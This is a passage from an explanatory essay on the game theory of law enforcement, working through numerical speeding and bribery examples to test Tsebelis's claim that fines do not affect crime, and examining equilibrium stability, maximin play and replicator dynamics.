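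Adding a third player can matter more. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, worked out general conditions for Tsebelis's result and found that it holds in only some games, depending on how the players are linked. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, gives a case where it fails. In that game, someone may bribe an official, who keeps the money and may return the favour, and an inspector may investigate.

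Suppose the official gains 20 by returning a favour and pays 100 if the inspector finds out. The official is then indifferent at an inspection rate of 0.2. The favour is worth 100 to the briber, the bribe costs 40, and a briber who gets caught pays 50. At that inspection rate, the briber breaks even when the official returns half of the favours. If the briber's penalty doubles to 100, the inspector can't respond by inspecting less, since the official would then return every favour. The inspection rate stays at 0.2, and the official has to return 60 per cent of the favours for the briber to break even again.

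The effect on crime depends on what the inspector gains or loses from an inspection. Suppose the inspector gains a net 30 for uncovering a completed deal and 10 for uncovering a bribe without a favour, and loses 10 if there was no bribe. Doubling the briber's penalty then reduces bribery from 33.3 to 31.3 per cent of encounters, but raises completed deals from 16.7 to 18.8 per cent. Doubling the official's penalty for returning the favour, while leaving the briber's at 50, cuts completed deals to 15.5 per cent.

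Ordeshook was right that the number of players can change the conclusion. But a private motorist needs no accomplice, so Tsebelis's game still applies when a thousand motorists each play against the police. Overloading a truck is closer to the bribery case if the haulier has to order the extra load and the driver has to agree to carry it.

Thomas Mayer responded to Tsebelis's 1990 article with the three-page *Comment on Tsebelis's "Penalty has no Impact on Crime"* (1991), but two economists published the most detailed criticism the following year.

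### Checks that become more expensive

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named Tsebelis's result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and argued that it holds only under narrow conditions. It fails if the police can announce an enforcement rate first and keep to it. They showed that it can also fail when both sides choose at the same time, if drivers can choose how badly to break the rule and police can choose how hard to enforce it. In that case, they found pure-strategy equilibria in which penalties affected crime.

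Giving drivers a range of choices isn't enough by itself, however, to make the fine affect how much they speed. Suppose drivers can choose any degree of speeding *s* between 0 and 1, with a gain of 40*s* − 20*s*² and a fine of 100*s* if caught. The police can make any number of checks at 10 each, and catching a driver is worth 40*s* to them. They break even on a check when *s* = 0.25, and drivers choose *s* = 0.25 if the police check 30 per cent of them. When the fine doubles to 200*s*, the police check only 15 per cent of drivers, and *s* stays at 0.25.

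What breaks the result is a change in the cost of checks. Go back to drivers who either speed or comply, and suppose that the police send out their cheapest patrols first, with officers who are on duty anyway, and pay overtime for the rest. Let the cost of one more check be 5 + 25*y*, so that it is 10 at the old enforcement rate of 0.2. The police add checks until the last one just pays for itself:

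$$40x = 5 + 25y$$

Drivers are still indifferent at an enforcement rate of *y* = 20/*p*. A fine of 100 gives an enforcement rate of 0.2 and a violation rate of 0.25. At a fine of 200, the enforcement rate is 0.1, the last check costs 7.5, and the violation rate is 7.5/40, or about 0.19. The higher fine lets the police drop their most expensive patrols, and the remaining ones are worth sending out even when fewer people speed. However high the fine, the last check always costs more than 5, so the violation rate stays above 0.125.

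According to Franckx, Tsebelis replied in 1993 that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's result came from non-linear payoff functions. He would be right in this example, because the effect disappears with a straight-line cost. The effect arose for the same reason in the example with officers whose private costs ranged from 5 to 15. But this does little to defend the theorem as a guide to policy, since few police forces can double their patrols at the same cost per patrol. Tsebelis's reply also contained a model with more than two actions. Like the model with private information, it led to his old conclusion, so neither feature is enough by itself to make fines matter.

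### Small and large changes in the fine

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also thought that the two-by-two game understates how much people respond. In their analogy, a shopper who must buy fifty apples or none may still buy none when the price falls, even though the same shopper would have bought two or three apples sold singly. Similarly, a driver who can only speed or comply may not react to a somewhat higher fine. In their simulations, the fine was irrelevant only when the change was too small to move the equilibrium to different actions. Rasmusen (2025), in *Abstracts of Rasmusen's Published Papers*, sums up the article as a warning not to push Tsebelis's reasoning too far.

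The running example has one such threshold, at a fine equal to the gain of 20. Below it everybody speeds, so a rise from 15 to 18 changes nothing. A rise to 22 creates the mixed equilibrium, and violations drop from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. Raising the fine further, even to 2,200, has no additional effect on speeding.

With more than two actions there are more thresholds. Take the earlier example in which drivers could also speed slightly, for a gain of 12 and a fine of 30, and raise only the fine for slight speeding:

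| Fine for slight speeding | Comply | Speed slightly | Speed heavily | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.114 |
| 50 | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.16 |
| 80 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.2 |

As the fine rises to 60, the police check more often, but drivers don't change their behaviour. Above 60, slight speeding is no longer worth the risk, and drivers mix between complying and speeding heavily. Total speeding falls from 100 to 25 per cent, but heavy speeding rises from 14.3 to 25 per cent because it is the only offence left that makes a check worthwhile. If heavy speeding causes most of the deaths, the reform could do harm.

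Franckx explains this pattern in general, for an agency that can't commit itself to an inspection rate. The fines determine which actions people mix between, but how often they choose each one depends only on what an inspection costs and what catching violators is worth to the agency. Small changes in fines therefore alter only how often the agency inspects, while large ones can switch people to other actions. Franckx sided mostly with Hirshleifer and Rasmusen but confirmed Tsebelis's account of what happens while people mix between the same actions. Franckx also concluded that no fine, however large, makes people comply with certainty, which is more pessimistic than either side's view.

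The example with three actions suggests how Tsebelis could produce a model in which even large changes in penalties made no difference. If both fines double, from 30 and 100 to 60 and 200, the police halve their checks, so every driver's expected fine stays the same and nobody has a reason to act differently. The same would be true if both fines rose a hundredfold. In a mixed equilibrium of this kind, multiplying all the fines by the same number has no effect on drivers, but changing the ratio between the fines can have a large effect.

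### Police who gain or lose from a higher fine

Chiarini and Marzano attack the theorem at a different point. They argue that it treats the payoffs of the two sides as independent, when a penalty that hurts the offender usually benefits the enforcer. Their main example is a tax game by the economist Luis Corchón. A taxpayer owes *T*. If the revenue agency audits an evader, it collects the tax plus a fine of *d* times the tax, and an audit costs *c*. In equilibrium

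$$\text{evasion rate}=\frac{c}{(1+d)T},\qquad \text{audit rate}=\frac{1}{1+d}$$

With a tax of 100 and an audit cost of 30, a fine of half the tax gives an evasion rate of 20 per cent and an audit rate of about 67 per cent. If the fine rises to the full tax, the evasion rate falls to 15 per cent and the audit rate to 50 per cent. The higher fine reduces evasion here because the agency keeps the money.

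The same thing happens on the road if the police keep part of each fine. Suppose their reward is 40 per cent of it and nothing else, so that *r* = 0.4*p*. A fine of 100 gives a reward of 40, and the equilibrium is the old one. Doubling the fine raises the reward to 80:

$$x^*=\frac{10}{0.4\times 200}=0.125,\qquad y^*=\frac{20}{200}=0.1$$

Doubling the fine halves both rates. In 1,000 trips, the police now make 100 checks and catch 12.5 drivers on average, who pay 2,500 in fines. The police keep 1,000 of that, which exactly covers the cost of the checks. Drivers paid 5,000 before the increase, so revenue from fines has also halved.

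In an intermediate case, the police get a fixed 20 for each catch plus a fifth of the fine. Doubling the fine then raises their reward from 40 to 60, and the violation rate falls to about 0.17.

The payoffs in a crime game can be independent, contrary to what Chiarini and Marzano say. If fines go to the national treasury, and a police force gets the same budget and the same credit for a ticket whatever its amount, then *r* doesn't depend on *p*. Franckx assumed exactly this. Whether it is true of a given police force depends on who gets the money. Dilmé and Garrett note that paying enforcers for catching offenders is often controversial or illegal, but that quite explicit incentives exist anyway. They mention the police department of Ferguson, Missouri, which focused on raising revenue through tickets, and point out that their model can represent this by setting the reward equal to the penalty.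 A police force with such an incentive might also write tickets that drivers don't deserve, a possibility that none of these formulas include.

A higher fine can also reduce the police's reward for catching a violator. Chiarini and Marzano remark that a harsher penalty calls for more careful prosecution. Suppose drivers seldom contest a fine of 100 but often go to court over a fine of 200, and the extra court cases cost the police an average of 10 more per catch. The reward then drops from 40 to 30, and doubling the fine raises the violation rate from 25 per cent to 33.

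The sign of the effect therefore depends on how *r* changes with *p*, which theory can't determine. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) splits the payoffs into their components and rebuilds the game using findings from empirical studies. In the revised game, more severe punishment may affect offending after all.

### Police who can't check enough drivers

So far we have assumed that the police can make as many checks as they want. Suppose instead that they have only enough officers to check 10 per cent of drivers. With a fine of 100, a driver who speeds gains 20 and expects to lose at most 10, so everyone speeds. The police would like to check everyone, since each check brings them 30, but they can check only 10 per cent.

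In this situation the fine does affect the violation rate. If it is 250, drivers are indifferent at an enforcement rate of 0.08, which the police can manage, so the mixed equilibrium returns and the violation rate falls from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. The threshold for the fine is the gain from a violation divided by the largest possible enforcement rate, here 20/0.1 = 200. Raising the fine from 100 to 190 doesn't change the violation rate, and neither does raising it from 250 to 500.

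Tsebelis's advice to change the payoffs of the police fails below the threshold. Halving the cost of a check or doubling the reward gives the police more reason to check, but they are already checking as many drivers as they can. Either the fine has to rise or the police need more officers. With a fine of 100, they would need enough officers to check more than 20 per cent of drivers.

The jump at 200 is so abrupt because all drivers have the same gain. If gains are instead spread evenly from 0 to 40, as in the earlier example, a driver speeds when the gain exceeds the expected fine. While the police are at their limit, that is 0.1*p*, and the share of drivers who speed is

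$$x=\frac{40-0.1p}{40}$$

| Fine | Violation rate | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Up to a fine of 300, every increase reduces speeding, as Becker would have predicted. Above 300, the police no longer need all their officers, so they cut back on checks as the fine rises, and speeding stays at 25 per cent, as Tsebelis would have predicted. A police force with one patrol for every ten thousand cars probably can't make as many checks as it would like, in which case higher fines should deter at least some drivers.

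### A simulation of German traffic policy

A recent computer simulation seems at first to support Tsebelis. *Modelling Traffic Policy with Drivers and Government Behavior using Evolutionary Game Theory* (Beregovenko, Kashcheev and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population of drivers and a population of regional governments. Drivers either keep to the speed limit or speed, and wear a seat belt or don't. Governments follow either a strict policy based on Norway's or a mild one based on Germany's. In each round, the program pairs drivers with governments at random, keeps the half of each population with the highest payoffs, recombines their characteristics and adds random changes. After the researchers adjusted the settings to match German figures, 74.6 per cent of the simulated drivers sped, compared with 74 per cent in reality.

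Beregovenko and colleagues then varied the upper limits of the fines. The speeding limits ranged from 50 to 200 euros under the mild policy and from 200 to 400 under the strict one. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination and used an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. The mild speeding fine had a significant effect on the share of drivers who sped (*p*-value 0.011), but the strict fine (0.52) and the combination of the two (0.67) did not. They nevertheless took the results as partial confirmation of earlier work by Bjørnskau and Elvik, and concluded that the size of penalties doesn't affect speeding.

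The tests can't support that conclusion. A large *p*-value means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a considerable one. If a higher fine appeared to cut speeding by two percentage points, with a standard error of three, the *p*-value would be about 0.5, but the data would also be compatible with a cut of seven points. Ruling out an important effect requires an estimate of its size and a margin of error, and Beregovenko and colleagues give only *p*-values for the fines. Their one significant result is not strong evidence of an effect either. They ran twelve tests, and if fines made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about one chance in eight of getting at least one *p*-value as low as 0.011.

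The design of the model is a bigger problem than the statistics. Its drivers lose nothing by paying a fine. Their payoff is measured in hours and depends on the length of the trip, the time taken up by police checks and crashes, and the risk of death. Fines appear only in the governments' payoffs, as income. A higher fine can therefore affect drivers only by changing which policy the governments adopt, so a large response from drivers would be surprising. In Tsebelis's game, drivers care about the fine, but raising it still has no effect on violations in equilibrium because the police respond by checking less. A simulation could test that claim only if its drivers lost something when they paid a fine and its governments could adjust how often they checked.

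## Checking whether the equilibrium is stable

Predictions about fines and inspection costs compare one equilibrium with another, so they are useful only if behaviour stays near an equilibrium once it gets there. We can partly check this from the payoffs alone, without equations for how the two rates change over time.

### The circle of best responses

Drivers speed when there are no patrols. The police then send out patrols, so drivers slow down. The patrols now catch nobody, so the police stop patrolling and drivers speed again.

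Each move benefits the side that makes it, but neither side is better off after a full cycle. Drivers gain 20 when they start speeding, lose 100 when the patrols arrive, and gain 80 when they slow down. The police gain 30 when they start patrolling, lose 40 when drivers slow down, and gain 10 when they stop patrolling.

The same cycle appears if the two sides can mix. On a square plot with the violation rate on the horizontal axis and the enforcement rate on the vertical axis, the drivers' best-response curve runs down the left edge from the top to a height of 0.2, because nobody speeds when checks are more frequent than that. At 0.2, any violation rate is equally good for drivers, so the curve crosses to the right edge, then runs down to the bottom right corner. The police's curve runs from the bottom left corner along the bottom edge to 0.25, straight up to the top edge, and then along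 the top to the right. The curves cross only at (0.25, 0.2).

The crossing point divides the square into four regions. The next table takes one point from each:

| Violation rate | Enforcement rate | Average payoff from speeding | Average payoff from a check | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 | More speeding, more checks |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −10 | 6 | Less speeding, more checks |
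| 0.1 | 0.3 | −10 | −6 | Less speeding, fewer checks |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | −6 | More speeding, fewer checks |

In each of the four regions around the crossing point, the players' incentives move them anticlockwise into the next region. There is no region where both players move toward the equilibrium. In the game of choosing a side of the road, by contrast, the curves cross three times, at everybody left, everybody right and an even mix. If more than half the population drives on the left, the rest have an incentive to switch to the left too.

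### What Nash's theorem guarantees

People sometimes say that a game like this has no stable equilibrium. This is consistent with Nash's theorem, which is only about whether an equilibrium exists.

One version of his proof makes the gap easy to see. It uses a rule that turns any pair of mixed strategies into a new pair. If an action's payoff is higher than the player's current average, the rule adds the difference to the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At an equilibrium, no action has a higher payoff than the average, so the rule changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one pair unchanged, and any such pair is an equilibrium.

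Applying the rule over and over is another matter. A rotating disc also has a fixed point, at its centre, but the rest of the disc never gets there. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that the process in Nash's own proof can cycle. In the running example it does so at once, even if the violation rate starts at its equilibrium value and only the enforcement rate is off:

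| Step | Violation rate | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games no deterministic rule that uses only the current strategies converges to the equilibria in the sense they require. Biggar and colleagues point out that the proof depends heavily on that strict sense of convergence and on an unusual game with a continuum of equilibria. In the speeding game, moving both rates in a straight line towards (0.25, 0.2) is an obvious rule that works.

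But nobody would have a reason to follow this rule. Drivers would have to know how much the police value a catch and speed less whenever the violation rate was above 0.25, even in weeks when speeding was the better choice for them. More realistic rules are uncoupled, meaning each side adjusts without using the other's payoffs. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) cites a 2003 result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game in a way that survives small disturbances.

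### A deviation that costs nothing

The theorem doesn't help, so we have to check the equilibrium directly. The quickest check is whether the game has a pure equilibrium, and the circle shows that it has none. The next is whether the equilibrium is strict. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict equilibrium as one in which every player has a unique best response, so anyone who deviates alone does worse. For example, everybody keeping left is a strict equilibrium.

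In the speeding game, a player loses nothing by deviating alone. Suppose drivers double their speeding to half of all trips while the police keep checking one driver in five. Over 1,000 trips, drivers gain 10,000 from 500 violations and lose 10,000 from the 100 that the police catch, so their net payoff is zero, as before. Every mixed equilibrium fails this check, because people mix only between actions with the same expected payoff.

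Any correction therefore has to come from the police. When half of drivers speed, a check brings in 10 on average, so the police check more and fewer drivers speed. The share of drivers who speed keeps falling after it returns to 0.25, because by then the police are checking more than one driver in five and speeding is still worse for a driver than obeying the limit.

Flokas and colleagues proved that only a strict equilibrium can be both stable and attracting under a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. The equilibrium here isn't strict, so it can't be both under these rules. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty term stops the player from putting all the probability on the leading action too soon. The proof follows a small set of starting points, measured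 in running totals. The rules can change the set's shape but not its volume, so it can't shrink to a point in the interior of the square.

An equilibrium can fail to attract nearby behaviour without repelling it. It is neutrally stable if behaviour that starts near it stays near it, without necessarily getting closer. This property is connected by So and Ma to whether both players could gain by moving together, counting for each player only the effect of that player's own change. In the game about sides of the road, both drivers gain if they lean to the left together, so the even mix is unstable. In the speeding game, whenever both rates move away from the equilibrium, one side gains from its own change and the other loses from its own. A small disturbance can then lead to a lasting swing that doesn't keep growing. For equilibria of this type, So and Ma also show that play settles close to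 the equilibrium under some gradual learning rules, in which players favour better actions without switching to them completely.

In Harsanyi's purification, people's gains and costs differ, so nearly everybody has a strict preference. These differences can help behaviour to settle, but only if people also react slowly enough. In the earlier example, drivers' gains range from 0 to 40 and officers' costs from 5 to 15. The equilibrium violation rate is about 0.205 and the enforcement rate about 0.318. If speeding rises to 25 per cent one week and everyone always responds fully to the previous week's behaviour, officers then check half of all drivers. The expected fine of 50 is more than anybody gains from speeding, so all drivers comply, the officers stop checking, and everybody speeds. The earlier cycle therefore returns, even though each person has a definite best action. If only one person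 in ten on each side reconsiders each week, however, the swings die out.

### Selten's result on games with two roles

Biologists use a weaker test than strictness, and some mixed equilibria pass it. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a population uses it, a small group using any other strategy can't spread. The newcomers must either earn less against the established strategy than it earns against itself, or earn the same against it but less against each other than the established strategy earns against them.

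The standard example is a contest between two animals over food worth 10, in which an injury costs 40. Hawks fight, and doves give way to them. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or get hurt, so they average −15. A hawk that meets a dove gets the full 10, and two doves average 5 each. Hawks and doves do equally well when a quarter of the animals play hawk. If the share of hawks rises to half, hawks average −2.5 and doves 2.5, so the share of hawks falls again. The mixture isn't a strict equilibrium, since a single animal loses nothing by always fighting, but it is evolutionarily stable because hawks do badly against other hawks.

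Speeding drivers don't suffer in this way, because in the game a driver never plays against another driver. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published in a journal in 1980) that if every contest is between two distinct roles, and both players know their roles, only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable.

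*Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011), a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof that no mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable when a strategy has two parts, one for each role. In the speeding game, the established strategy might be "as a driver, speed a quarter of the time; as the police, check one driver in five". Suppose a few newcomers always speed as drivers but behave like everyone else as police. Against the established strategy they earn the same as everyone else, because drivers are indifferent between speeding and not speeding. For the equilibrium to be stable, they would therefore have to earn less than everyone else when they meet other newcomers. But newcomers also check one driver in five as police, so speeding pays no less than usual and the newcomers are at no disadvantage. The same argument works for any equilibrium in which a player in either role has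 more than one best response, which includes every mixed equilibrium.

When the hawk-dove game has roles, with one animal owning the territory and the other intruding, the mixture is no longer evolutionarily stable, but two strict equilibria are. In one, the owner fights and the intruder gives way, and in the other they do the reverse. The speeding game has no strict equilibrium, so it has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

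The biological story fits traffic loosely, since people don't inherit their driving and few of them switch between the roles of driver and police officer. But the proof reveals the same gap as the strictness check. At the equilibrium enforcement rate, an increase in speeding makes speeding less attractive only if it first changes what the police do.

### Is it worth randomising at all?

The economist Manfred Holler doubted that the players would choose the equilibrium. A cautious player can use a maximin strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In the running example, this means that drivers always comply and the police never check, and each side gets 0 whatever the other does. Both sides also average 0 in equilibrium, so randomising gains them nothing over the maximin strategy.

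The mixed strategy also exposes both sides to losses. A driver who speeds on a quarter of trips averages 0 only if the police check at the equilibrium rate, and averages −20 if they check everybody. Police who check one driver in five lose 2 per driver if everybody complies. Either side could also average more than 0, but only if the other makes a mistake.

Harsanyi called games of this kind unprofitable and recommended the maximin strategies. Ismail (2014) reports in *Maximin equilibrium* that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler were less sure what to recommend, but also leaned towards maximin. Aumann later wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, Andreozzi (2002) calls the inspection game notoriously troublesome because its equilibrium is never strict and because maximin secures the same payoff as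 the equilibrium. Holler thought the second problem might explain why economists struggle to make clear predictions about law enforcement.

The objection can change the predicted effect of a fine. Holler's *Fighting Pollution When Decisions Are Strategic* (1993) shows that a policy's effects may depend on whether a polluter and the police play equilibrium or maximin strategies. With Kim and Kim's payoffs, a driver who speeds with probability *x* gets an average of 3 − 2*x* when there is a check and 2 + 2*x* when there isn't. A cautious driver, who plays maximin, makes the lower of the two as high as possible by choosing *x* = 0.25, where they are equal. If a higher fine lowers the payoff for speeding past a patrol from 1 to −3, the average payoff with a check becomes 3 − 6*x* and the cautious driver speeds with probability 0.125, while the equilibrium violation rate stays at 0.25. Tsebelis's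 result doesn't apply to cautious drivers because a maximin strategy depends on the player's own payoffs.

The strength of Holler's objection depends on the harm from speeding, which played no part in computing the equilibrium. Suppose each violation lowers the police's payoff by 20, whether or not they catch the driver. Never checking could now leave them with −20. The most cautious strategy is to check half of all drivers, which gives the police −5 whatever drivers do, again the same as their equilibrium payoff. If the harm is 50, the most cautious strategy is to check everybody, which guarantees only −20, while the equilibrium payoff is −12.5. In the running example, the police can secure their equilibrium payoff only if the harm from a violation is no more than 40, the reward for a catch, so Holler's objection is weaker when speeding does more harm than that.

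However, a guarantee describes only the worst case. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) argue in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that players should care about what they actually get. If the police check everybody and cautious drivers comply, the police get −10, which is better than their equilibrium payoff of −12.5, and drivers still get 0.

None of these cautious pairs is an equilibrium. If drivers always comply, the police prefer not to check, and if the police never check, drivers prefer to speed. Caution is reasonable for a side that has no idea what the other will do, but the two sides can't both expect it of each other, because a side that expected it would do something else.

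Ismail adds that the case for maximin is fragile. He takes an unprofitable game and gives both players an extra action that neither would use in the original equilibrium. That equilibrium remains, but the maximin strategies change completely. For example, suppose the police could also close the road, at a cost of 100 to themselves and 5 to anyone driving on it, and drivers could stay at home at a cost of 1. The police would never want to close the road, so the old equilibrium is unaffected. But a driver who plans only for the worst case now stays at home.

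Experiments justify the doubts about equilibrium play, but they don't show that people turn to maximin instead. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had volunteers play two such games, and neither the equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game.

### When there really is no equilibrium

Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many actions, so it does not apply when drivers can choose any speed. Such games often still have an equilibrium, as in the earlier example where the gain and the fine both changed smoothly with the degree of speeding. However, an equilibrium may not exist when there is a sharp cut-off.

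Suppose a driver can go up to 20 km/h over the limit and gains 1 for each km/h over it. The police are known to tolerate anything less than 10 over, and from 10 upwards the fine is 100. As before, a check costs the police 10 and a catch is worth 40. If the police check more than 10 per cent of drivers, going 20 over brings less than 10 on average, so the driver does better by staying just below 10 over. Going 9.9 over is better than 9.8, and 9.99 is better still. There is no highest speed below 10 over, so the driver has no best response.

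Mixing doesn't help, because a mixed strategy in equilibrium can use only best responses. If the police check 10 per cent of drivers or fewer, drivers have only one best response, which is to go 20 over the limit. But then every driver is worth catching, so the police want to check everybody. No enforcement rate is part of an equilibrium, so the game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

Small changes to the rules bring an equilibrium back:

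| Change | What three drivers in four do | What one driver in four does | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 over is also tolerated | 10 over | 20 over | 0.10 |
| Speeds count only in whole km/h | 9 over | 20 over | 0.11 |
| The speed gun is imprecise | 8 over | 20 over | 0.12 |

In the last row, the chance that a check leads to a fine rises steadily from zero at 8 km/h over the limit to certainty at 12. For a driver who speeds up from 8 towards 10, the extra risk therefore outweighs the extra gain. The gradual rise also removes the jump in the payoffs. A mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists when payoffs change continuously and each player chooses from a closed, bounded range.

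Even without any of these changes, the two sides can come as close to an equilibrium as they like. If three drivers in four go 9.99 over, one in four goes 20 over and the police check 10 per cent, nobody can gain more than 0.01 by switching. No real speedometer is that accurate, so a missing equilibrium of this sort matters little in practice. The restored equilibria are all mixed, however, and a driver at 20 over does exactly as well as one who stays within the tolerance, so they fail the strictness check as the original equilibrium did.

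## Tracing violations and enforcement over time

Whether the swings around the equilibrium grow, shrink or stay the same size depends on how people adjust as well as on the payoffs. In the running example, the violation and enforcement rates circle the equilibrium forever if people gradually copy whoever does better, but spiral outwards if they copy in weekly steps. The rates settle if choices are slightly noisy.

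### Drivers and inspectors who copy each other

Ishikawa and Fontanari start from individual drivers and inspectors. Two randomly chosen drivers each meet an inspector, and the first driver then compares payoffs with the second. If the second did better, the first switches to the second's action with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by the largest amount that anyone can gain by switching, which is 80 in the running example. Inspectors copy each other in the same way.

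A law-abiding driver who compares notes with an unpunished speeder is 20 worse off, and starts speeding with probability 20/80, or one in four. A speeder who has just paid the fine is 80 worse off than a law-abiding driver and always stops. No other comparison changes how a driver behaves. If each driver makes one comparison, the violation rate therefore changes on average by

$$x(1-x)\left[\tfrac14(1-y)-y\right]=\frac{x(1-x)(20-100y)}{80}$$

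The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears because copying needs one speeder and one law-abiding driver. Change is slow when either kind is rare, and it stops when one kind disappears.

For general payoffs, and with the 80 absorbed into the unit of time, the same reasoning gives an equation for each side:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(g-py),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(1-y)(rx-k)$$

These are the replicator dynamics. Speeding spreads when it has a higher payoff than complying, at a rate proportional to the difference, and checking spreads when checks bring in more than they cost. The name comes from biology, where Taylor and Jonker proposed the equations in 1978 for types of animal that reproduce at different rates. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) derives them from three models: reproduction, imitation, and a learning rule that favours actions with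 high accumulated payoffs. The three models lead to the same equations only when each step is very small.

### Closed orbits around the equilibrium

Near the equilibrium we can replace the curved equations with straight-line ones. Let *u* be the violation rate minus 0.25 and *v* the enforcement rate minus 0.2. For small *u* and *v*,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-p\,x^*(1-x^*)\,v=-18.75\,v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=r\,y^*(1-y^*)\,u=6.4\,u$$

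Excess enforcement lowers the violation rate, and excess violations raise the enforcement rate. Neither rate has any direct effect on its own change, so nothing damps the motion. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives *d*²*u*/*dt*² = −120*u*, which is the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. The eigenvalues, the two numbers that describe how such a system moves, are ±10.95*i*. Their real part, which would show growth or decay, is zero, and their imaginary part is the speed of rotation:

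$$\omega=\sqrt{\frac{gk(p-g)(r-k)}{pr}}=\sqrt{120}\approx 10.95$$

A full cycle takes 2π/10.95, or about 0.57 units of time. One unit stands for 80 comparisons per person, so if everybody makes one comparison a week, a cycle takes about 46 weeks. Enforcement peaks a quarter of a cycle, or between 11 and 12 weeks, after violations do.

A zero real part doesn't settle the question by itself, because the small terms left out of the straight-line equations could still make the swings grow or shrink. They don't, because the full equations keep one quantity constant:

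$$H=x^{k}(1-x)^{r-k}\,y^{g}(1-y)^{p-g}$$

To check this, take the logarithm of *H* and differentiate. The terms in *x* contribute (*k* − *rx*)(*g* − *py*) and the terms in *y* contribute (*rx* − *k*)(*g* − *py*), and these add up to zero. In the running example the tenth root of *H* is *x*(1 − *x*)³*y*²(1 − *y*)⁸. It is largest at the equilibrium and falls to zero at the edges of the square, so its contour lines are closed loops, like those around a hilltop on a map. Each pair of starting rates lies on one loop and stays on it:

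| Starting rates (violation, enforcement) | Range of violation rate | Range of enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.77 | 0.03 to 0.54 |

Ishikawa and Fontanari call these loops stable limit cycles, but mathematicians use that term for a cycle that attracts nearby paths, which these loops don't do. If a one-week police campaign moves the rates off their loop, they follow a different loop from then on. The size of the swings therefore depends on where the two sides started and can't be computed from the payoffs alone.

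The averages can. Dividing the equation for enforcement by *y*(1 − *y*) gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=rx-k$$

After a full cycle *y* is back where it began, so the left-hand side averages zero. The right-hand side must average zero too, so the average of *x* is *k*/*r*. By the same argument, the average of *y* is *g*/*p*. On both loops in the table, drivers violate 25 per cent of the time and the police check 20 per cent of drivers, on average. A similar calculation shows that catches average five per hundred trips and both sides' payoffs average zero, the same as at the equilibrium.

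Andreozzi found both the oscillations and the averages in 2002, in a model with two large populations. He also answered Holler's suspicion that cautious players would make the prediction wrong, by showing that the average violation rate still equals the Nash value if some players on both sides always play their maximin strategies. For example, suppose one driver in ten always complies, whatever the police do. The police still add patrols whenever more than a quarter of all drivers speed, so the other nine drivers speed 27.8 per cent of the time on average, and the overall rate is still 25 per cent. The average would differ from the Nash value only if more than three quarters of drivers never sped.

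Andreozzi states the result for all payoff-positive and payoff-monotone dynamics, two broad families of rules under which actions with higher payoffs spread at the expense of those with lower payoffs. The swings persist under these rules, but the exact average depends on growth being proportional to the payoff advantage. If the police take up profitable patrols twice as readily as they drop unprofitable ones, checks must lose money on average over a cycle, so the average violation rate is below 25 per cent.

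### Adjusting in steps, or at once

Police and drivers don't adjust continuously, since police forces draw up rosters for a week or a month at a time and drivers form their impressions over many trips. Suppose everyone makes the comparison once a week, at the same moment and using the same week's rates. The violation rate then moves by *x*(1 − *x*)(20 − 100*y*)/80 a week and the enforcement rate by *y*(1 − *y*)(40*x* − 10)/80, and the closed loop becomes an outward spiral. Near the equilibrium, a swing grows by about 54 per cent in each 46-week cycle, so a deviation of one percentage point grows to about 3.6 points after three cycles.

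*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the reason geometrically. In continuous time, the two rates move around a circle. A discrete step follows a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly further out than it began. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't stop it. With steps a tenth as long, the swing still grows by about 4 per cent per cycle.

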